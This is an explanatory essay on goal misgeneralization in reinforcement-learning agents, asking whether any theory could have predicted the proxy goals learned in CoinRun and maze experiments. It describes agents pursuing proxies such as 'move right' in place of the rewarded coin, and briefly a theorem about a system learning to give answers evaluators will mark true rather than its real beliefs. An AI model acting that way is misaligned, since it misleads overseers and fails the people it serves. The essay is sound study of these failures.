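# Could any theory have predicted the wrong goals that reinforcement-learning agents learned?

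## Goal misgeneralization and what counts as predicting it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In the best-known example, an agent playing the simple video game CoinRun learned to run and jump to a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it and continued to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported this case and three others, the first experimental demonstrations of the phenomenon. Each wrong goal seems natural in hindsight, but it is much less obvious that anyone with a theory of learning would have predicted it from the training levels alone.

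### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines the standard terms. At each step, an agent receives an observation of its environment, which in these games is the picture on the screen, and chooses an action, such as moving left or jumping. The environment returns a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the return is the total reward over an episode, here one attempt at a level. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t* for some γ just below 1. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value.

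The policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. All four experiments used an actor-critic method, which gives the network two outputs. Murphy's textbook overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the actor as the policy itself and the critic as a learned estimate of the reward still to come. This estimate serves as a baseline. If an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, the update makes that action more likely in similar situations, and if it leads to less, the update makes it less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm used, PPO, which alternates between playing and updating and makes several passes over each batch of play. In the 2022 experiments, the agent played 256 steps in each of many parallel copies of the game, the algorithm made three passes over that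 batch, and the cycle repeated for 200 million steps.

Reward affects such an agent only by changing its weights. It is not part of the observation, and these networks keep no memory between frames. Once training stops, an agent that runs past the coin gets no signal that it missed a reward. The critic never chooses actions and affects the actor only during training, so the two outputs can favour different things.

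The games come from Procgen, a suite of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built to stop agents from memorizing, and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates every level at random, varying the layout, the artwork and the placement of obstacles. Each game shows the agent a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and accepts 15 actions. Agents overfitted badly to small sets of levels, and needed as many as 10,000 before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. Agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on one fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several, but learned almost nothing they could use when the sequence changed. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, so the agents' skills carry over to new levels.

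### A wrong goal as opposed to a lost skill

An agent can fail in a new environment because it no longer acts competently. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization, and in slides on the work they illustrate it with a CoinRun agent that received images with altered contrast. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts competently, but it earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward. The intended goal is what the training reward directly rewards. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training.

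Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, it avoided obstacles as well as before but followed the partner and was repeatedly penalized. It scored far below zero, while aimless movement would have scored around zero. The agent kept following even though its observations included its past rewards.

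A misgeneralizing agent scores badly on a correct reward function, unlike an agent that scores well on a badly written one while doing something the designer dislikes. The word "goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a desire or a representation of a goal inside the network. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues require that the agent still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it there. Without this requirement, an agent that cannot reach the coin might be mistaken for one pursuing a different goal.

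To distinguish purposeful behaviour from a malfunction that merely looks purposeful, Langosco and colleagues use a formal test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares two explanations of a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions. A "device" explanation maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system acts more or less optimally towards it. A falling stone is better explained as a device, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. Describing the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes a huge list of weights, while describing it as an agent takes one short sentence, "it wants to win". Formally, the test averages the probability of the trajectory over a list of possible goals to get *p*(agent), and over a set of possible devices to get *p*(device).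 Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and *p*(agent) is, on average, larger than *p*(device). On scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid, the method put the probability of "agent" at 0.9999 for a path that went straight to the goal's old location, and at 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so for the trained agents Langosco and colleagues watched the behaviour and proposed a goal that fitted it.

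### When the failure can arise

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills; otherwise the agent memorizes action sequences and fails when something changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. The second condition follows from the agent's success in training, since whatever it learned to pursue there must have correlated with reward.

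They add that these conditions are not sufficient. Almost any realistic task needs varied training, and proxies are very common. In their view, the outcome depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxy uses simpler features or ones the model's biases favour, or because it yields reward more often along the way.

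Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the second condition precisely. They call a level "distinguishing" if the best way to pursue the proxy is not also a best way to pursue the intended goal, so an agent that pursues the proxy there can earn less reward. A distribution shift (a difference between the environments used in training and those met afterwards) is dangerous when there are few distinguishing levels in training and many afterwards.

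Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible return, so if α is no greater than ε, training could end with this policy. In the CoinRun training levels α was zero, so even perfect optimization would not have ruled it out.

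### The four experiments

All four use modified Procgen games.

- In CoinRun, the coin is the only source of reward and in training it always lies at the far right, next to a wall. With the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignores it and heads for the end of the level.
- In a maze game, a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training is always in the top right corner. With the cheese somewhere else, the mouse goes to the corner.
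- In a second maze, the agent earns reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. Faced with a yellow gem and a red line, it usually goes to the gem.
- In Keys and Chests, opening a chest pays and uses up a key, and the training levels hold twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumber chests two to one, the agent goes out of its way to collect all the keys before it opens the last chest.

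The yellow gem case differs from the others because the training reward doesn't determine whether the agent should pursue colour or shape. Choosing the gem counts as misgeneralization only if we assume the designer wanted lines. The case is still a fairly clean test of theories, because location favours neither object. Keys and Chests is also unusual, because collecting keys is an imperfect proxy even in training, where a key earns no reward until the agent uses it to open a chest.

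### The standard for an advance prediction

An advance prediction states which goal an agent will learn, using the training environment, the network and the algorithm but not the test result. Many explanations of the four cases sound like predictions but would not meet this definition. An account predicts a wrong goal only if it lists the candidate goals, ranks them by something measurable before the test, and could have ranked a different goal first.

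Listing the candidate goals is hard. "Reach the coin", "reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" all produce much the same behaviour on CoinRun's training levels, and Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that their agent was heading for a tall, left-facing wall. A theory that predicts only "something to do with position" usefully rules out the coin but doesn't distinguish between reaching the wall and moving right. The agent/device formalism uses an explicit list of goals and can compute a probability for each. But it computes these from the agent's trajectory in the new environment, so it diagnoses a learned goal rather than predicting it.

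The ranking must be based on a measurement that someone could make beforehand. Langosco and colleagues remark that moving right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn" than reaching the coin. If the only evidence of ease is that the agent learned it, the remark is circular. To avoid this, someone could train separate agents on each goal alone and count the steps each needed, or choose a measure of complexity in advance and compute it for both goals.

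A theory deserves credit for predicting an agent's goal only if a different goal would have counted against it. Langosco and colleagues give three reasons to expect an agent to learn one proxy over another: the proxy is simpler, the network's biases favour its features, or it brings reward more often. Without a rule for weighing these reasons, almost any outcome could have been explained afterwards. The maze agent went to the yellow gem, but if it had gone to the red line instead, one could have said that its network favoured shape.

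Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show how such a standard can be met. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with different target objects. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and counted how often it reached each object first or reached neither. Their model describes an agent by ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the model, and simulates how each stage of training would shift them. It then predicts the frequency of every outcome, and Brown and Young score each prediction by its divergence from the observed frequency. On training histories they had not used to fit it, the model predicted better than uniform guessing and several simplified versions of itself, including on two-stage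 histories when they had fitted it only to one-stage agents. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model's treatment of order adds little.

This is a real forecast, with many candidates and many ways to be wrong. But Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 shared settings to the test behaviour of other agents with the same kind of network in the same kind of maze. Someone asked in 2021 where a CoinRun agent would go if the coin were moved had no such data from similar agents, and would have needed a theory that works from the training set-up alone.

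### Whether, which, and how much data

People who write about these cases often conflate three questions: whether a failure will occur, which goal the agent will learn, and how much extra training data will remove the problem. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

The argument about α and ε is as firm as any in the field, but it shows only that an agent can learn a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterize this possibility "rather than modeling inductive bias". Their theorem takes the proxy as given. It holds equally for the end of the level, the wall, or any other goal that fits the training levels, so it can't be used to predict which of them an agent will learn.

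Even a hundred thousand CoinRun levels contain no distinguishing level if the coin is always at the end, and adding more such levels would not change that. The important quantity is the share of levels where pursuing the proxy loses reward, which Langosco and colleagues varied directly in CoinRun. Training can search for such levels even when the proxy is unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best achievable. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can increase this shortfall by moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy close to the optimum of this contest is also close to optimal under every distribution over the available levels, assuming that the adversary can generate distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. In their experiments, existing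 versions of the method misgeneralized less than standard training did, but still misgeneralized in some cases. A remedy can therefore work without predicting the wrong goal, so its success is not evidence for a theory that claims to predict it.

Langosco and colleagues left a question for future work: "what kinds of proxy objectives are agents most likely to learn?" Shah and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on random effects, such as the network's initial weights, as well as on inductive bias. If repeated training runs produce different goals, a theory could at most give a probability for each goal. In the four experiments of 2022, the behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, so if a theory predicted the wrong goal there, random variation between runs would not explain the error.

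## What the CoinRun agent learned

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left edge of a level and gets past lava, saws and moving enemies to reach the coin by the right wall. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

The actor and the critic are separate networks on top of a shared base, so both use the same features. The base is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture to detect patterns. Its design follows an earlier system called IMPALA. Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

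Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the agent never practiced turning back for a coin or standing by the end wall after missing one. It faced both situations in the tests, which makes some of the results harder to interpret than they look.

For the main test, the researchers generated new levels and put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared gaps on its way to the end of the level, and it sometimes collected the coin just by running into it.

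### How often an agent finds the coin by accident

These accidental pickups make goal misgeneralization harder to measure. Langosco and colleagues recorded it when the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. But even an agent that couldn't see coins would sometimes collect one, because the coin often lies in its path. They therefore worked out how often this would happen and used the result as a baseline for complete indifference to the coin. The agent trained with the coin always at the end misgeneralized less often than an indifferent agent would, so the coin may have had some influence on where it went.

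Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. For comparison, a fixed routine that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down collected it 55.50 per cent of the time. So an agent can collect more than half of the coins by accident if it keeps moving right.

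The remaining gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance, since the sampling error on each figure is about 0.2 points. But it could arise without coin-seeking. A trained agent avoids hazards that kill an agent following the fixed routine, so it gets further and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation, and they show a level in which the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind the agent. For scale, they briefly retrained an agent on a reward estimate that did pick out the coin, and it collected 71.70 per cent. Their percentages can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

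Shah and colleagues made a better comparison in their own replication by testing the same agent with visible and invisible coins. An agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly identical rewards in both cases, which suggests that it collected the coins by accident. They averaged the results over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Because they used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, the failure is not specific to PPO. Forgetting a coin once it leaves the screen does not explain the failure either, since their network had a memory and could in principle remember the coin.

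It is still unclear whether the coin attracts the agent slightly or not at all. The invisible-coin comparisons support slightly different conclusions, and the two groups used different networks.

### A few displaced coins in training

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, placing the coin randomly in anywhere from none to 20 per cent of the training levels, and tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. One reader of the first published results estimated from the graph that 2 per cent had cut the failures to about a third.

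This measure may miss some misgeneralization, because an agent that dies before reaching the end of a level isn't counted as misgeneralizing, even if it had no tendency to go for the coin. In the first version of the experiment, reported in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common in training. Those deaths could in principle explain some of the fall in misgeneralization.

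Average reward does not have this problem, because a dead agent earns nothing. Shah and colleagues measured reward, and they too found that a modest change in training fixes the behaviour. They varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20 per cent of the level collected coins anywhere in the test levels. Their published videos show this agent going to the coin, while an agent trained with the coin at the end runs to the wall and stays there until time runs out.

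The two interventions differed in how many coins they moved and how far. In the 2 per cent experiment, almost every training level was unchanged, but the few displaced coins could be anywhere. Shah and colleagues displaced the coin in about two thirds of their levels, but never by much, since every coin lay 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along the level.

This second agent learned to collect coins even in parts of the level where it had never met one. The game's layout probably helps, because the picture scrolls to keep the agent in the centre, and a coin on a ledge halfway through the level looks much like a coin on a ledge near the end. Once training has made the coin affect the actor's output, the same filters can respond to it in either place. Nothing in the original training levels made the coin matter separately from the end of the level.

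### Coin, wall or direction

Moving the coin rules out "reach the coin" as a description of the original agent's behaviour. The agent could still be heading for the end wall or just moving right, and these look the same on an ordinary level. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable so the agent could pass through it. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

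This is strong evidence against a policy that steers towards the wall from either side, but weaker evidence against one that approaches the wall and never learned to stop there, since training episodes ended on arrival and stopping never affected the reward. "Move right" is still the simplest description of what the agent did, and Langosco and colleagues adopt it.

The researchers tested the critic separately by comparing its estimates of future reward on 950 images. The images came from the beginning, middle and end of levels, and from beyond the end, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

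On the training levels, the critic's estimate should rise somewhat towards the end, because the reward is closer and so discounted less, and because fewer hazards remain. But the estimate wrongly stays high at the end when there is no coin to collect. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, it peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor then moved the agent on to places that the critic rated lower.

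Langosco and colleagues also computed attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The researchers interpret the maps cautiously because it is often unclear whether an object raises or lowers the estimate, and they acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat. The comparison of 950 images is better evidence because it measures the estimates directly.

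### Why the actor and the critic differ

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, possibly because they compute different things. The critic has to estimate future reward, which changes along the level, so it needs a visual marker for the end, and a tall wall works well. The actor only has to choose a button. Some form of moving right is correct in most training frames, apart from the timing of jumps and the occasional pause for an enemy, so the actor doesn't need a marker for the end of the level. Koch and colleagues had already suggested that agents learn such a policy because it is simple in terms of actions.

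PPO does not force the two outputs to agree outside training. The critic's estimates shape the actor's updates only in situations that the agent visits. On the training levels, moving right always led towards states to which the critic gave high values, so there was no disagreement to correct. The agent never encountered the space beyond a permeable wall during training.

Langosco and colleagues call the result a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The intended goal is the coin, but the critic's estimates track the wall, and the actor moves right. Repairing the critic might therefore not be enough, because an actor trained with a critic whose estimates tracked the coin could still misgeneralize.

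It also makes "the learned goal" ambiguous. The phrase could mean the goal that best describes the agent's behaviour, which is moving right, or whatever the network has come to associate with reward, which is being at the wall. In 2021, Koch and colleagues described the CoinRun proxy both as "move right" and as reaching the far right end of the level, as if these were the same. A forecast of "the end of the level" would have seemed right at that point. After the permeable-wall test, the same forecast fits the critic but is slightly wrong about the actor.

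*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention by behaviour alone, and applies the definition to CoinRun by considering what happens when the coin is directly in front of the agent. The agent trained with the coin at the end still goes to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for it to go there. An agent trained with varied coin positions stops travelling to the end, and by this definition it did intend to get the coin. The test depends only on the actor, so a network with the same actor and a different critic would get the same result.

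### Whether the network detects the coin

Before anyone moved the coin, a published study had found evidence that a CoinRun agent valued it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a convolutional network trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps, by which point it failed only about one level in 200. The researchers looked for recognizable features in a middle layer and calculated how much each one raised or lowered the critic's estimate of the chance of success. One feature responded strongly to coins and usually raised the estimate. In one episode, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared beside a wall. The network wrongly detected it as a coin, and the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step.

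The team that first moved the coin also ran this published network in its modified levels. The network behaved just like the team's own agents, ignoring the coin unless it happened to run into it and going on to the end. This counts against the natural conclusion from the earlier evidence, that the agent was after the coin. The comparison is imperfect because Hilton and colleagues had trained the network on the original CoinRun, whose graphics differ slightly from those of the Procgen version used for the modified levels. But only the coin stopped mattering, and the network kept its skills despite the difference in graphics.

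Part of the explanation is that these attributions concern the critic, whereas the actor chooses the moves. Hilton and colleagues also pointed out a weakness in their method. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and even the false coin appeared next to a wall. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and the effect on training levels would be much the same. We can therefore infer little from the size of the coin's contribution about how the critic would respond to a coin on its own.

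Hilton and colleagues had stronger evidence for other objects. When they edited the network's weights to remove the feature that detected saws, the share of levels that the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, which shows that the feature affected the agent's behaviour. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins. If they had removed the coin feature and found that the agent still finished its levels, they might have discovered the problem before anyone moved a coin.

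Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied the same question near the network's output. They trained an agent on the ordinary levels and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. They then trained a third policy, on the modified levels, to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. One version of this policy, which received the raw picture, called on the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was in view and never when there was none. Another version received only the agent's features from the layer just before its output. It called on the expert 6.1 per cent of the time when a coin was in view and 13.4 per cent when there was none. It did so mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

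The version with the raw picture shows that information about the coin was useful, so the other version would presumably have used it if the agent's features had made it easy to read. Trinh and colleagues infer that those features do not represent the coin at all. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the information could be present in a form that the third policy failed to learn to use. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on each layer to detect whether the coin is present.

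The two findings are compatible because they concern different layers. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in the third of five convolutional layers, while Trinh and colleagues looked at the last layer before the output. A network can detect coins in an earlier layer and discard the information before it chooses an action, and doing so did not reduce the agent's reward in training.

Trinh and colleagues also measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. It was most often uncertain when it reached the far right wall, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. So the wall affects the actor, at least when it is solid and the episode does not end there. "Move right" describes where the agent goes, but its policy responds to more than hazards.

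### What an account of the result has to reproduce

The actor's behaviour follows a direction, even though the coin was the only source of reward and was present at every success. A theory that ranks only objects, or only visual features, could not have predicted this. Brown and Young's model, for example, includes colours and shapes but not directions. Any list of candidate goals for CoinRun has to include patterns in the agent's own actions.

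A satisfactory theory must also allow the actor and the critic, the network's two outputs, to learn different things from the same levels and reward. The levels alone can't explain this difference, so the theory has to include what each output computes and how training adjusts it. A theory that assigns one goal to the whole network will be wrong about at least one of the outputs.

If the figure from Armstrong and colleagues applies here, an agent that ignored coins would still have collected about 59 per cent of the displaced ones by accident. Coins were displaced in 2 per cent of training levels, so the agent would have missed the coin in about 41 per cent of those, or roughly 0.8 per cent of all training levels. Ignoring the coin would therefore have reduced its reward by less than 1 per cent. By the argument about rare distinguishing levels, the agent might still have learned the wrong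 goal with a difference that small.

Displaced coins were a small share of training, but the agent still had many chances to learn from them. If episodes averaged 100 steps, 200 million steps would contain 2 million episodes, about 40,000 of them with a displaced coin. An account that makes the two goals equally easy to learn would have trouble explaining why the preference for moving right appeared in all ten training runs when nothing opposed it. But a loss of under 1 per cent was enough to overturn that preference in most cases, which would be hard to explain if the coin were very hard to learn.

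## Spurious correlation and underspecification

The simplest explanation of the CoinRun result is that the coin was always at the end of the level during training. A feature is spuriously correlated with reward if it occurs with reward in training but does not cause it. In CoinRun, the correlation between reaching the end of the level and receiving the reward was perfect, so the reward could not lead PPO to prefer a policy that seeks the coin over one that moves right.

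In the strongest version of this account, failure is the normal outcome. The designer knows that the coin is the point of the game, but that knowledge isn't part of the training. The network gets pictures and rewards, and the designer's goal is one of many that fit them equally well. On this view, an agent that learned to seek the coin would need more explanation than one that ran past it. Langosco and colleagues come close to this position when they call goal misgeneralization "unavoidable" in CoinRun and the maze. But they add an important condition, that the algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour.

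### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in supervised learning, where a network learns to predict labels from examples. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. These predictors may still behave very differently on data from other sources.

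Underspecification differs from a case where the training data favour the wrong feature. Some skin-cancer classifiers rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image, in which case the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use them, and every network trained on those data should show the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a predictor that used the right features would do just as well, but training won't necessarily produce it. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a procedure sensitive only to performance on examples like the training data will return "an arbitrarily chosen predictor" from the equally good ones.

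CoinRun is underspecified, since a coin-seeking policy would also have earned full reward. D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by retraining the same network from different random seeds and checking whether the copies diverge on specially designed tests. They found such divergence in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The CoinRun agents lacked this usual symptom, since they all failed in the same way. The rewards didn't distinguish between the two policies, but something in the network or the algorithm consistently favored the same one.

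Brown and Young found a similar regularity in their maze agents. The 108 agents in this analysis were trained with one target object per maze, so the reward did not determine which of two objects they should prefer. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, so the agents' preferences were fairly orderly even though the training reward had not imposed them.

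### The parallel with inferring rewards from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer what reward it is maximizing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why the observer may fail. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The serious problem, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in another.

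Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to *x*. An observer can never tell which by watching longer in the same maze, but can find out by moving the walls. One new layout reveals that *y* is rewarding, and another shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any environment can recover the rewards to any fixed precision, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes with rewards of up to 10, their best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on its worst square.

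Langosco and colleagues see the same ambiguity in their own agents. The designers of a CoinRun agent know the reward but are unsure which goal the agent will learn from it, whereas the observer knows the behaviour but is unsure of the reward. In both cases, the situations in which two goals would lead to different behaviour are missing. The permeable wall in CoinRun was the kind of experiment Amin and Singh recommend, a change to the environment that made it possible to distinguish two explanations of the same behaviour.

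The parallel also shows that the account lacks a rule for choosing among the solutions that fit. A researcher who can observe only one environment has to write down such a rule for rewards, such as a preference for those that are zero almost everywhere. A CoinRun network also ends up with one of the many policies that fit, but nobody wrote down the rule that selects it.

### Distinguishing levels and Theorem 1

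Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the argument as a theorem. They say a level is distinguishing by a margin *C* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible return under the intended goal. α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β is the larger share after training.

Theorem 1 extends the earlier argument about α and the slack ε to what happens after the shift. If α is at most ε, then some policy is good enough in training, pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift, and falls more than β*C* short of the best return there. The proof constructs a policy that follows a best route to the proxy on every level. On each distinguishing level, it takes one that falls more than *C* short of the best return, and on other levels it can take any of them.

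Suppose there are 10,000 training mazes, with the cheese in the corner in 9,900 of them and elsewhere in 100, so that α is 1 per cent, and the best policy averages 0.90 on both kinds. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.90 on the 9,900 mazes and, at worst, earns nothing on the other 100. Its overall average is then 0.891, which is 0.009 below the best. Training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best could stop at this policy. Now suppose that 95 per cent of later mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and that going to the corner earns over 0.5 less than the best policy in each of those. The same policy then averages more than 0.475 below the best.

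The converse doesn't hold, because a policy that always pursues the proxy may still be good enough when α is greater than ε. A mouse heading for the corner sometimes runs into the cheese, so it loses less than 1 per level on average. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the bad policy when α is small, since a coin-seeking or cheese-seeking policy is within ε of the best too.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more recent theorem of the same form. It considers an AI system that learns to answer questions from feedback that is always correct in training. The system is meant to report its own beliefs, but it could learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. The paper proves that training may produce a system that does this if the procedure is indifferent between agents that perform optimally under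 every shift. Real training procedures may well favor some of these agents over others, and the theorem does not establish which ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a guarantee for minimax regret, in which the agent tries to minimize its regret, or shortfall from the best possible return, while an adversary picks the levels where that regret is largest. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so the optimum is zero. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on the adversary's choice, which is the worst case, and thus on any distribution over the available levels. The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun.

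### Experiments with rare distinguishing levels

To test these results, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13-by-13 grid, modelled on earlier ones. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it usually sits on a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. In the third, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, included 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. They also confirmed that the agents that failed were still competent. These agents did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys.

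Under standard training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, agents in the corner and key games kept learning the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough. In CoinRun, 2 per cent largely corrected the agent.

The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. One of them stores the levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short and trains on them repeatedly. Another, called ACCEL, also makes new levels by changing those levels slightly at random. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret, computed by solving each level, it worked in all three games at every positive share they tested. So a training process can find one useful level in 100,000 and make more like it. When there were no distinguishing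 levels at the start, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them.

Outside a simple grid, nobody can compute the exact regret. The more realistic versions estimate it by comparing the agent's recent returns with its best return so far on the level. In the key game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. An agent rarely does well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate understates how much better the agent could have done.

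Longer training helped a little. In the dish game with α at 0.1 per cent, the standard agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since more training should reduce ε. But at lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did less to prevent misgeneralization than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

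The change from one goal to the other was also gradual. The researchers tested one trained agent from each set-up on 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Many agents reached the cheese in some positions and not others, and the region where they succeeded tended to grow with α. Descriptions such as "pursues the corner" or "pursues the cheese" fit the agents at the extremes better than those in between.

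### Why correlation cannot choose between goals

A second designer might want the CoinRun agent to reach the end of the level and reward it for doing so, but always put a coin there as decoration. If the episode ends in the same place, the observations and rewards in training are identical to those in the original experiment. Training would produce the same agent, and this designer would be satisfied with it. Someone relying only on correlation would have warned both designers to expect failure, and would have been wrong about the second.

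Correlation is symmetric, so the coin predicts the end wall exactly as well as the wall predicts the coin, and both correlate equally well with reward. Correlation therefore can't explain why the critic's estimates followed the wall, let alone why the actor learned to move in a particular direction. Nor does the fact that many goals fit the data show that most designers would get a goal they didn't intend. That inference assumes each goal is equally likely, but neither designers nor networks pick goals at random, and the result would depend on how finely one divides up the goals.

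Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive bias out of their theorems, but one of their experiments shows how much it matters. In the dish game, the agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. In training levels where the cheese and the dish coincide, they differ only in how the input represents them. The researchers therefore marked the dish on six grids and the cheese on only one, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they cut the dish to one grid, standard training became fairly resistant to misgeneralization, even at small values of α, while more dish grids made it much more vulnerable.

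The levels, the rewards and α were the same throughout, so the correlation was too. The only change was how easy it was to read the dish from the input. The researchers had in effect predicted the wrong goal in advance from their knowledge of the input, which Theorem 1 does not use.

### Can skewed data break the tie?

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make the most precise attempt to explain why a learner would use a spurious feature that it doesn't need. Their running example is a classifier that tells cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. They deliberately make the task easy. The animal's shape determines the label perfectly and a linear classifier can use it, while the background predicts the label correctly only most of the time. The classifier often uses the background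 anyway, and they identify two causes.

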